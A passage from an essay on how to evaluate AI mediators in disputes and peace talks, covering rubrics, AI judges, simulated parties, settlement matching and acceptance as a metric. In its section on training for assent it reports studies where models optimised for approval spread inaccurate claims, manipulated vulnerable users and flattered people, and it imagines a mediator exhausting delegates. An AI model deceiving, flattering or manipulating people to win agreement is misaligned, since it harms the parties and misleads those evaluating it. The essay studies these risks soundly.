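| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 | +6.9 |
| Average | 26.7 | 37.1 | +10.4 |

Gemini dropped from first place to fifth. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and each 2025 score is based on only three answers, so some of the changes may be due to chance. The rise in the average is harder to attribute to chance, because five of the six models improved.

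The models' worst fault in 2025 was giving advice without asking any questions first. They averaged 0.06 out of 10 for finding out the user's goals and 0.18 for checking the context. To tell which offers a user should refuse, an adviser has to know what the user wants and what they could get without a deal.

Adding one paragraph of instructions to the prompt raised the models' average score by 17.3 points, according to IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025). For IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* (2025), researchers put the paragraph before the Syria and Mexico scenarios and gave them to the same six models. Among other things, it told the models to check the facts and the user's goals before advising, for instance by asking clarifying questions. ChatGPT then scored 59.7 and DeepSeek 50.3, the only two passes in any of the tests.

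| Dimension (out of 10) | Original test | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out the user's goals | 0.06 | 2.82 |
| Checking the context | 0.18 | 4.65 |
| Risks and contingencies | 2.19 | 5.80 |

One paragraph added to the prompt raised the average score more than a year of new model versions did. But IFIT had written that paragraph from its own rubric, so the models effectively had the scoring criteria. The comparison is also uneven, because the retest left out Sudan while the earlier scores for ChatGPT and DeepSeek covered all three scenarios. Still, the result suggests that the models could already do much of what the reviewers wanted but didn't do it unless asked.

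The rubric scores how well advice follows professional practice. No one checked whether the advice led to talks or a settlement. An answer could include all the right questions and a warning about every risk, yet still recommend terms that the other side would reject. The rubric is therefore more useful for detecting bad advice than for identifying good terms.

### AI judges

Expert reviewers are slow and expensive, so some researchers use one AI model to grade another. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Moderation to Mediation*, using 737 hostile discussions from Reddit. For each discussion, three leading models suggested principles that a good mediator should follow, a fourth merged the lists, and human annotators checked the result. Twelve models then assessed what had gone wrong in each discussion and wrote a message to calm it. A small model, LLaMA-3-8B, graded their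 work against the principles on a scale from 1 to 10.

All twelve models averaged between 7.81 and 8.41. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 8.21, the same as GPT-5. Calming an online quarrel may be easy enough for a small model to do well, but it seems at least as likely that the judge couldn't tell good work from very good work, since it was much weaker than several of the models it was grading. The scores are too close together for the ranking to be much use in choosing a mediator.

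The researchers also used a small model to predict how the quarrelling users would have replied to the mediator, whose messages no Reddit user saw. They concluded that mediation made the replies less hostile. However, their table of results has no figures for the same discussions without a mediator, so it doesn't show how much hostility fell.

In a separate comparison, the AI's messages were longer and harder to read than those of human mediators, who asked more questions. A judge that rewards thoroughness could give a high score to a message that an angry person would not finish reading.

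An AI judge can agree with experts fairly well on some questions. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI judge's ratings of simulated mediations with those of legal experts. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for the risk that a dispute would go to court, 0.52 for how far the parties had converged, and 0.36 for how satisfied they were. The experts agreed with each other no better about satisfaction (0.34), so the AI judge may have been about as good as a human at rating it.

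But a model's agreement with experts doesn't show that either can predict what happens next. The disputes in these transcripts were simulated, so no one's predictions could be checked against a real lawsuit.

### Simulated parties

Chen's team built the simulation from 330 civil disputes in a database published by China's Supreme People's Court. DeepSeek-V3 played the mediator and all the parties. Each mediation had five stages:

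1. Everyone receives a summary of the dispute.
2. The parties state their claims.
3. The mediator receives the facts and drafts a solution.
4. The parties bargain over it for up to five rounds.
5. The mediator writes a final solution, and each party chooses "accept", "uncertain" or "reject".

A mediation counted as a success only if every party chose "accept". Of the four methods, this comes closest to measuring acceptance, although the parties were machines.

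With no instructions about how to behave, the parties settled 82 per cent of the time. The researchers then told either one party or all of them to adopt a particular style:

| Style | Success if one party adopts it | Success if all adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% |
| Compromising | 95% | 99% |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% |
| Competing | 29% | 11% |

Changing the parties' instructions cut the success rate from 99 to 11 per cent. To predict whether a real government would accept a proposal, a user first has to decide which style describes that government, and that decision largely determines the result. The American officials who disagreed about Jonas Savimbi in 1992 would have given a simulation opposite instructions, and each group would probably have got the answer it expected.

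High acceptance did not mean that the parties were satisfied or the terms were sound. When all the parties were accommodating, they settled 97 per cent of the time but scored only 53 out of 100 for satisfaction. Chen and colleagues suggest that such parties agree outwardly while hiding their dissatisfaction. When DeepSeek-V3 mediated without access to a legal database, it cited only 30 per cent of the legal provisions that human experts had listed for the disputes, so a real party with a lawyer might have objected.

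To check the simulation's realism, legal experts reconstructed how 20 of the real disputes might have gone in mediation. In half the disputes, the experts thought the simulated parties communicated more effectively than those in the reconstructions, and they preferred the reconstruction in only one. Comparisons of the two versions on 18 other aspects, such as the clarity of the claims and the feasibility of the solution, were mostly ties.

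This is evidence that the simulated conversations look plausible to lawyers, but not that the simulated parties accept what real ones would. The real mediations were confidential, so the experts' versions were reconstructions. The database also describes how disputes were resolved, so it probably contains few failures to check the simulated refusals against.

### Matching past settlements

A fourth method compares a model's proposal with what real parties agreed to. A mediator tried this with twelve disputes and described the results on the Kluwer Mediation Blog. The prompts took a model through steps that included summarising the dispute, estimating the probability of each outcome at trial, calculating an expected value and suggesting a settlement figure. In all twelve disputes, the figure was within 10 per cent of the real settlement.

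Suppose a claimant is suing for £200,000 with a 60 per cent chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side £30,000. The claim is worth £120,000 on average. After costs, the claimant can expect to gain £90,000 and the defendant can expect to lose £150,000. Any settlement between those figures is better for both sides than a trial, and £120,000 is the midpoint.

Suppose the claimant believes the chance of winning is 80 per cent, while the defendant believes it is 40. The claimant expects £130,000 from a trial, but the defendant expects to lose only £110,000, so no figure satisfies both. A neutral model that puts the chance at 60 per cent would propose £120,000, and both sides would refuse. The twelve disputes in the test had all settled, so the test could not show how often the model would propose a sensible figure that neither side accepts.

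The mediator had also refined the prompts while knowing the real settlements, and runs an experimental AI dispute service. A fairer test would finalize the prompts before trying them on new disputes. It would also compare the model with a simple rule, such as splitting the difference between the last two offers. Some of the mediators in the Santa Clara presentation gave a model the offers made so far, ran mock negotiations several times, and got within 5 per cent of the outcome. That is impressive only if the last offers were still far apart.

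Even a correct figure may not persuade the parties. The mediator on the Kluwer blog thinks most parties would ignore a number that seemed to come from nowhere, because people learn partly through a long negotiation that they won't get a better offer.

The method has further problems when applied to wars. Models are trained on text about famous peace agreements, so one that reproduces the Good Friday Agreement may have memorized it. A fair test would need agreements that were signed after the model's training ended, or confidential ones. A match also shows only that the model proposed terms that were once signed. A model that exactly reproduced Rwanda's Arusha Accords would get full marks, even though the agreement collapsed and genocide followed.

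### Why a simulated yes may not predict a real one

A mediator could test hundreds of drafts on simulated parties without risking a real negotiation. But a simulated party has nothing to lose. It has an outside option only if someone describes one in its instructions, and the real leader may be hiding that information. A simulated rebel commander won't act as if he fears assassination by his own followers unless the model has learned to imitate that fear well.

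When one model plays every role, the simulated parties may also misunderstand each other less often than real enemies would, because copies of the same model are more likely to interpret an ambiguous phrase such as "security arrangements" the same way.

An AI party may be too stubborn or too compliant, depending on the model and its instructions. The jersey disputes failed far more often when GPT-4o played the buyer than when people played both sides. In different disputes, parties played by DeepSeek-V3 usually settled. Mediators therefore can't simply discount simulated parties' answers as too agreeable.

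*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) compares the language, emotions and strategy of AI pairs with those of human pairs in long, angry disputes. Such comparisons can expose an unrealistic simulation, but an agent could argue exactly like a human and still accept a different offer than the human would.

A direct validation would use real proposals, some that the parties accepted and some that they refused. Researchers would record the simulated answers before the real ones were known. The test needs the refused proposals because without them, a simulation that always predicted acceptance would look perfect. Suppose the real parties accept 50 of 100 proposals, and the simulation predicts acceptance for 82 per cent of both the accepted and the refused ones. Only 41 of its 82 predicted acceptances are correct, so a predicted acceptance leaves the chance of a real one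 unchanged at 50 per cent. If a better simulation predicts acceptance for 45 of the accepted proposals and 15 of the refused ones, a predicted acceptance raises that chance to 75 per cent.

Few peace processes produce enough proposals for such a test, and the parties often keep them secret. Researchers could start with labour disputes or small claims, where there are many cases, though success there would not guarantee success in a war.

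The researchers could also check whether simulated parties react to changes in an offer as people do. For example, if offers of money calmed simulated moral absolutists, the simulation would contradict what Ginges and colleagues found and steer a mediator towards the wrong terms. Because that study may be in the models' training data, the researchers would need to run a new experiment with people and compare its results with the simulation's before publishing them.

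## Should AI mediators be judged by whether the parties accept?

The easiest way to judge a mediator is to count how often the parties accept a settlement. Acceptance matters, because even perfectly fair terms are useless if one side refuses them. But the mediator with the most acceptances is not necessarily the best. An AI mediator trained to win acceptances might learn to win them in ways that harm the parties.

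### The argument for acceptance

The argument has three premises:

1. A mediator has no power to impose terms.
2. The parties know their own interests and constraints better than the mediator does.
3. A proposal that the parties don't accept changes nothing.

It concludes that acceptance is the right test of a mediator's work.

A mediator, almost by definition, can't impose terms, but one with powerful backers can come close, as the threats of sanctions against Darfur's rebels showed. An AI mediator has no army or aid budget, but the government that runs it might, so a party's acceptance may reflect that government's power more than the mediator's skill.

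The parties usually know their own interests best. A mediator may not know that a president would lose the army's support by giving up a particular fort, and the president's refusal can be the first sign of it. But a party can be wrong about the facts that determine its interests, such as its chance of winning the war. Its refusal is then better evidence of what it believes than of whether the terms are good. Leaders may also know their own interests but ignore those of the people who fight.

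The claim that an unaccepted proposal changes nothing is the weakest of the three. Chester Crocker proposed trading Cuban withdrawal from Angola for Namibian independence. The proposal went unaccepted for years, then became the core of the 1988 settlement. Colombia's voters rejected the 2016 accord, which led to a revised one. A rejected proposal can also do harm. Only one rebel leader signed the Darfur proposal, and it left the rebels more divided.

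The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all three premises were true, because two proposals that the parties accept can differ in how honestly the mediator presented them, whom they hurt and how long they last. The argument does succeed against scoring a mediator only on the terms it proposes, because that method would give full marks to an equal division that one side is certain to refuse.

### What a system trained to win assent might learn

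Training a mediator on acceptance is different from testing it by acceptance. Training rewards whatever raises the score, so anything the score leaves out can get worse. None of the AI mediators described earlier was trained on real parties' acceptances, but researchers have trained models to win other kinds of agreement.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models argue for political positions in conversations with 76,977 British adults. In one method, the system drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. The Habermas Machine chooses group statements in much the same way, by predicted endorsement. With open-source models, choosing replies this way increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by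 2.2 points. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model told to make up information was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. The persuasive set-ups put more factual claims into the conversation, and more of those claims were wrong. An AI mediator could therefore mislead the parties even if nobody designed it to.

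In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Dishonesty mostly increased, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In the election task, the share of one model's messages containing disinformation rose from 5.7 to 7.0 per cent. In the social media task, it rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent for one model but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent for the other, so this kind of training doesn't always increase dishonesty.

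An average can also hide manipulation of a few people. In Williams and Carroll (2024), *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, models learned from simulated users' approval. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. If a mediator behaved this way, an inspector who tested it on ordinary disputants might find nothing wrong, even though it manipulated inexperienced or frightened delegates.

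Flattery is a subtler problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that advice from a flattering model made people less willing to repair a conflict, but they trusted the model more and rated its answers more highly. The flattering model was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. These models advised only one person, whereas a mediator needs both sides to agree. But a mediator that met each side privately could tell each that they were right, which would get it good ratings and make a settlement harder.

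Manipulation can't always be detected from its results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, about two-thirds of whom talked to Gemini 3 Pro. The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8 per cent when it wasn't. Yet the instructions made it no more successful at changing people's views on policy. This suggests that a mediator could give up such tactics and lose few acceptances. The results also differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two, so a mediator that behaves well in one country still needs testing in others.

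An AI mediator might also wear people down, since it can keep sending new proposals through the night until an exhausted delegate signs to make it stop. None of these experiments tested this, and most of their conversations lasted only minutes.

### Informed consent as a reply

Someone who defends acceptance as the test can answer that agreement obtained by deceit or exhaustion isn't real acceptance. Professional mediators already take this view. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, require the parties' decision to be voluntary and uncoerced, with each party making free and informed choices. They forbid mediators from undermining those choices for the sake of "higher settlement rates" and from knowingly misrepresenting important facts. They also advise against fees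 that depend on the result.

Training an AI mediator on acceptance would be much like paying it a fee that depends on the result of each case. The human mediators in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* had a similar incentive, because they lost their bonus if the dispute ended in a walk-away.

The *Model Standards* concede that a mediator can't personally ensure that a choice is free and informed, but researchers can at least test whether it is. They can ask each party, without the mediator present, what the terms require of it, what the other side has promised, and what will happen if it refuses. They can also check the mediator's factual claims against the record and let the parties reconsider after a break. In one of the 2025 persuasion experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the change in people's opinions remained after a month. If a conversation with a mediator raised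 support for a deal by 10 points and the gain faded at the same rate, about 4 points would be left by the time the troops were supposed to move.

Suppose 60 of 100 disputants accept a mediator's terms. Of these, 48 can correctly describe their main obligations, and 42 of the 48 still accept the terms a week later. The mediator's informed acceptance rate is 42 per cent. Another mediator with only 50 acceptances might do better on this measure. Waiting a week is risky, though, since people may die in that time and spoilers have time to attack. In a war, a mediator may have to get the ceasefire signed at once and apply the waiting period only to the political terms.

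### Bargaining power and a fairness floor

A fully informed party may still accept terms because its bargaining position is weak. In the four-issue example, suppose B will accept anything above 40 points. The mediator knows only that A's minimum is between 60 and 75, with every value equally likely. If the mediator proposes 66/58.3, A has a 40 per cent chance of accepting. If it proposes 75/50, A is certain to accept. A mediator scored on acceptance would therefore propose 75/50, because the 8.3 points B loses do not affect its score. A also has a reason to keep its minimum secret, since the mediator's uncertainty can get A a better offer.

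One reply is to set a fairness floor, a minimum standard that terms must meet before acceptance counts as a success. The United Nations already sets one for its mediators, who can't endorse an agreement that grants amnesty for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes or gross violations of human rights, even if the parties are willing to sign it. It distinguishes impartiality from neutrality because a mediator can treat the parties even-handedly and still uphold certain principles.

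A floor can also prevent a settlement. Suppose it guarantees B at least 50 points and A's outside option is 78. The most A can get while B has 50 is 75, so the mediator can't propose anything that A would sign. Without the floor, the two sides could agree on 78 points for A and 47 for B. B prefers that to fighting on for 40, so the floor leaves B worse off even though it is meant to protect B.

This is a good reason to base the floor on a few basic rights instead of points. A ban on amnesties for mass murder protects people whom the negotiators may not represent, and equal legal rights for both populations allow many divisions of land and revenue. The parties should also know the floor before talks begin. If they learn of it only when they are about to sign, they may suspect the mediator invented it to help the other side.

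### People outside the room

An agreement can satisfy everyone who signs it by harming someone who doesn't. In Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game, any two of the three players could make a deal that left the third with nothing. A mediator that served only those two would have a perfect acceptance rate.

In peace talks, two armed groups can similarly divide a province's mines between them and leave its inhabitants without revenue or protection. The United Nations warns that talks involving only armed groups may signal that violence is rewarded, which could encourage others to take up arms.

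Ratification is a partial answer, because a vote lets many of these people reject the terms. But a majority can approve a deal that harms a minority, and refugees abroad or people in neighbouring countries may have no vote. An evaluation therefore needs a separate record of harm to outsiders. Before signing, someone other than the mediator should list the groups the terms affect and ask them what they expect to lose. Whoever makes the list can later check what happened to each group.

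### From a signature to compliance

Many peace processes fail after the signing. The parties may take this risk into account by signing only if they trust each other enough. But a party that intends to cheat will also sign, and judging a mediator by acceptance gives its signature the same weight as an honest party's.

A mediator can also win acceptance by making the terms vague, which leaves the parties to dispute their meaning later. The United Nations therefore advises mediators to make agreements as precise as possible.

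There is some evidence that AI systems face the same trade-off. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. It compares ten ways of producing a group statement. No method was best both at representing the agents' opinions and at giving a policymaker something definite to act on. The comparison covered only ten deliberations, and AI judges did the scoring. *ProMediate* (2025) tests AI mediators in simulated group negotiations and measures how far a group moves towards consensus. It also reports a trade-off between short-term movement and longer-term alignment.

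A favourable opinion is even weaker evidence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI led people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. An approach that relied on facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst of eight at getting people to sign it.

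That experiment included only eight approaches, and the other only 15 combinations of model and approach, so the researchers could have missed a moderate link between opinions and actions. Signing a petition is also much easier than handing over a rifle. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of choosing an AI mediator by how highly people rate its statements.

### Terms, process or durability

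People who reject acceptance as the test have proposed three main alternatives.

Supporters of judging the terms can argue that a mediator controls what it proposes but not when an army will tire of fighting, so acceptance partly measures luck. Terms can also be inspected at once, before anyone has died because of them. This is a good reason to examine the terms, but Adjusted Winner and Nash's formula recommend different terms for the same dispute, so a judge who uses either has already chosen a definition of fairness.

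Others would judge the process, and some of them object to treating consensus as the goal at all. They mainly criticise the Habermas Machine. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that it overemphasises agreement and confines people to a private space. They contribute only by producing opinions and rating statements, which he thinks gives them a secondary role in their own deliberation. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whose moral views it includes. According to Zaghouani's summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe also argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to end in consensus.

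In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra criticizes the Habermas Machine on more practical grounds. Its designers measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether people came to respect, trust or understand each other. Sætra thinks that people learn what others value through friction and disagreement, which the machine lets them avoid. He also worries that people who see an AI as neutral will examine its statements less critically.

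These critics write about democracy, where citizens can disagree for decades under the same laws. Enemies in a war can't do so safely, so agreement is worth more to them. But Sætra's criticism applies even more strongly to peace talks, because former enemies have to rely on each other after they sign. His case would be stronger with evidence that people who argue face to face keep their agreements better than people who only rate a machine's drafts.

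Durability appeals to people who think the purpose of a peace process is to stop the killing. It is the hardest standard to satisfy with clever wording or flattery. But it takes years to measure, and by then developers will have replaced the model that mediated. It also depends on peacekeepers, neighbouring states and harvests, which the mediator doesn't control. Judging a mediator only on durability would reward it for avoiding difficult wars. An agreement can also last because one side is too frightened to challenge it.

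### A stage-by-stage evaluation

Each of these standards fits some stages of a peace process better than others, so evaluators can use all of them at different stages.

| Stage | What to record | When |
|---|---|---|
| Before a proposal | The mediator's forecast of each party's answer, or its advice to wait | Before the parties see the terms |
| Leaders sign | Acceptance, understanding of the terms, subjective value | At the signing and again after a break |
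| Constituents ratify | Votes, or whether members and fighters follow their leaders | Before the hardest steps begin |
| Terms are carried out | The share of its promises that each side has kept | On fixed dates, such as 30, 90 and 365 days after signing |
| Peace lasts | Any return to violence, or to court in a civil case | After one, two, five and ten years |
| Every stage | False or manipulative statements, and harm to outsiders | Throughout |

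**Forecasts.** A mediator that understands the parties should be able to predict their answers. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting, is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability of a yes, and *o* is 1 if the party accepts and 0 if it refuses. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If a mediator gives a proposal a 90 per cent chance and the party refuses, it scores 0.81 for that forecast. If it had said 20 per cent, it would have scored 0.04.

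The parties themselves have to say whether they accept a proposal, because an AI delegate's yes is poor evidence that its user would agree. On the website that Low and colleagues describe, opinions that AI agents wrote from stored profiles were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing their users about the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, but the agents seem to have filled gaps in their knowledge with the model's own habits.

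**Advice to wait.** A mediator should get credit for recognising that no deal is possible yet. Researchers can test whether it recognises this in experiments where they set the outside options themselves. Suppose a deal is possible in 60 of 100 disputes. One mediator makes a proposal in every dispute and settles 45. A second advises waiting in 30 of the 40 hopeless disputes and in 6 of the other 60, and it settles 42. Judged only by the number of accepted proposals, the first mediator is better. But the second makes 30 fewer hopeless proposals and reaches only three fewer settlements. It is the better mediator if a hopeless proposal does more than a tenth as much harm as a settlement does good.

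In a real war, nobody knows for certain whether a deal was possible. A mediator that advises delay should therefore say what would have to change and when to try again, so that others can check its judgement. Otherwise it could protect its record by never proposing anything. The United Nations wants mediators to be free to pause or withdraw if the parties are negotiating in bad faith, if the emerging terms would violate international law, or if outsiders are manipulating the talks. Pausing or withdrawing for these reasons should not count as a failure by the mediator.

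**Subjective value.** Negotiators care about more than the terms of a deal. Jared Curhan of MIT and two colleagues developed a questionnaire that measures how negotiators feel about the outcome, their own performance, the fairness of the process and their relationship with the other side. The answers would provide some of what Sætra finds missing. A delegate who feels humiliated may also be less willing to defend the deal at home.

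But parties can feel good about a bad deal. In preliminary results that Michelle Vaccaro of MIT presented at a summit organised by Harvard's Program on Negotiation (2025), instructing chatbots to be warm made the people they negotiated with more satisfied but led to worse objective outcomes. Instructing them to be dominant as well improved both. Evaluators should record subjective value after the talks and again months later, but developers shouldn't train a mediator on it alone, because the research on flattery suggests the mediator might learn to flatter the parties.

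Zaghouani suggests that a random sample of participants review a draft before the full group votes on the revised version, with a minimum turnout. In a peace process, a sample of each side's supporters could reveal strong opposition while the negotiators can still change the text. Greek Cypriots had no such opportunity before the 2004 referendum.

**Compliance.** Evaluators should count kept agreements as a share of all the disputes a mediator took on, not just those it settled. Suppose two mediators each take on 100 disputes. The first settles 80 and the second settles 50, and in each case the parties keep 40 of the agreements. The first has the higher acceptance rate, at 80 per cent compared with 50. The second has the higher compliance rate among settled disputes, at 80 per cent compared with 50. As a share of all disputes, both score 40 per cent. But the first has also produced 40 broken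 agreements, compared with the second's 10, and each of these may have left somebody disarmed or out of pocket.

Adding all these measures into one total would be a mistake. Under IFIT's rubric, for example, an answer could give unsafe advice and still pass if it did well on other criteria. Mediators should be required to be honest, respect basic rights and avoid serious harm to outsiders, and no number of acceptances should offset a failure to do so. Those that meet these requirements are best compared by whether the parties keep their agreements.

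Mediators may find it easier to report acceptance than later outcomes. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* keep what happens in mediation confidential unless the parties or the law allow otherwise, but they let mediators report whether the parties reached a resolution. Evaluators who follow the parties for a year need their permission at the start.

### How many disputes a fair test needs

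In the jersey experiment, 54.2 per cent of disputes without a mediator ended in a walk-away, compared with 47.3 per cent of those with the AI. The usual formula for the number of disputes that researchers need in each group to detect such a difference is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two walk-away rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With these rates,

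*n* = 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.00476 ≈ 820

The jersey experiment had fewer than 60 disputes in each group. If the AI really reduced walk-aways by this much, an experiment that small had only about an 11 per cent chance of showing it.

Zaghouani calculates that 64 people per group would be enough for a study of endorsement, assuming an effect of half a standard deviation. The difference in walk-aways is much smaller, about 0.14 standard deviations. Researchers who plan for large effects will keep running studies that can't detect small but useful ones.

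Testing compliance takes even more disputes. If people keep 71 per cent of settlements, the rate of full payment that McEwen and Maiman found for mediated small claims in Maine, the AI would raise the share of disputes that end in a kept agreement from 32.5 to 37.4 per cent. Detecting that increase would take nearly 1,500 disputes per group. The increase would disappear if people kept only 62 per cent of the AI's settlements because it had talked some of them into deals they couldn't afford.

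Wars can't provide such numbers. Suppose a new method of mediation raised the share of agreements that hold for five years from 46 to 56 per cent, a great achievement. A trial would need about 780 agreements, split between two equal groups, to detect the difference. Högbladh counted 216 worldwide from 1975 to 2011. Those agreements also came from very different wars, and no government would let a researcher choose its mediator at random.

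### Learning from smaller disputes

Small claims courts are the most practical place to start. They handle many similar cases, and the agreed sum and the payments are easy to check. A court could randomly offer people an AI mediator, a human one or the usual procedure, and follow every case for a year. Anyone who refused the AI would need another option, but the researchers would still have to count them in the group offered it. Otherwise the AI might look good only because cooperative people had chosen it.

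Other disputes would test other parts of the problem. Colleagues and neighbours have to keep dealing with each other, so researchers could see whether an agreement improves their relationship. In a labour dispute, union members may vote on what their leaders have negotiated, and a strike is a costly outside option for both sides. Ohio State University's JusticeTech project, described at the Program on Negotiation summit, is developing online dispute resolution with AI for eviction and truancy cases. A truancy agreement between a school and a parent also affects a child who may have had little say in it, so these cases could show whether a mediator protects people outside the talks.

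Some of what researchers learn should carry over to wars. They could find out whether a mediator tells the truth when a lie would close the deal, whether it can predict a refusal, and whether it stops when it should. They could also check whether people still understand and support their agreements months later. But a court can usually enforce a small claims settlement, and neither side has to give up the weapons that protect it. Neighbours are also rarely defending a holy site or at risk of being killed by their own commanders for compromising.

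Failure in these smaller disputes would therefore be more informative than success. If an AI mediator misleads people to settle a $500 claim, nobody should trust it with a ceasefire. Good performance would justify a narrow trial in a peace process. For example, the AI could forecast each side's response to a prisoner exchange while a human mediator decides what to propose.
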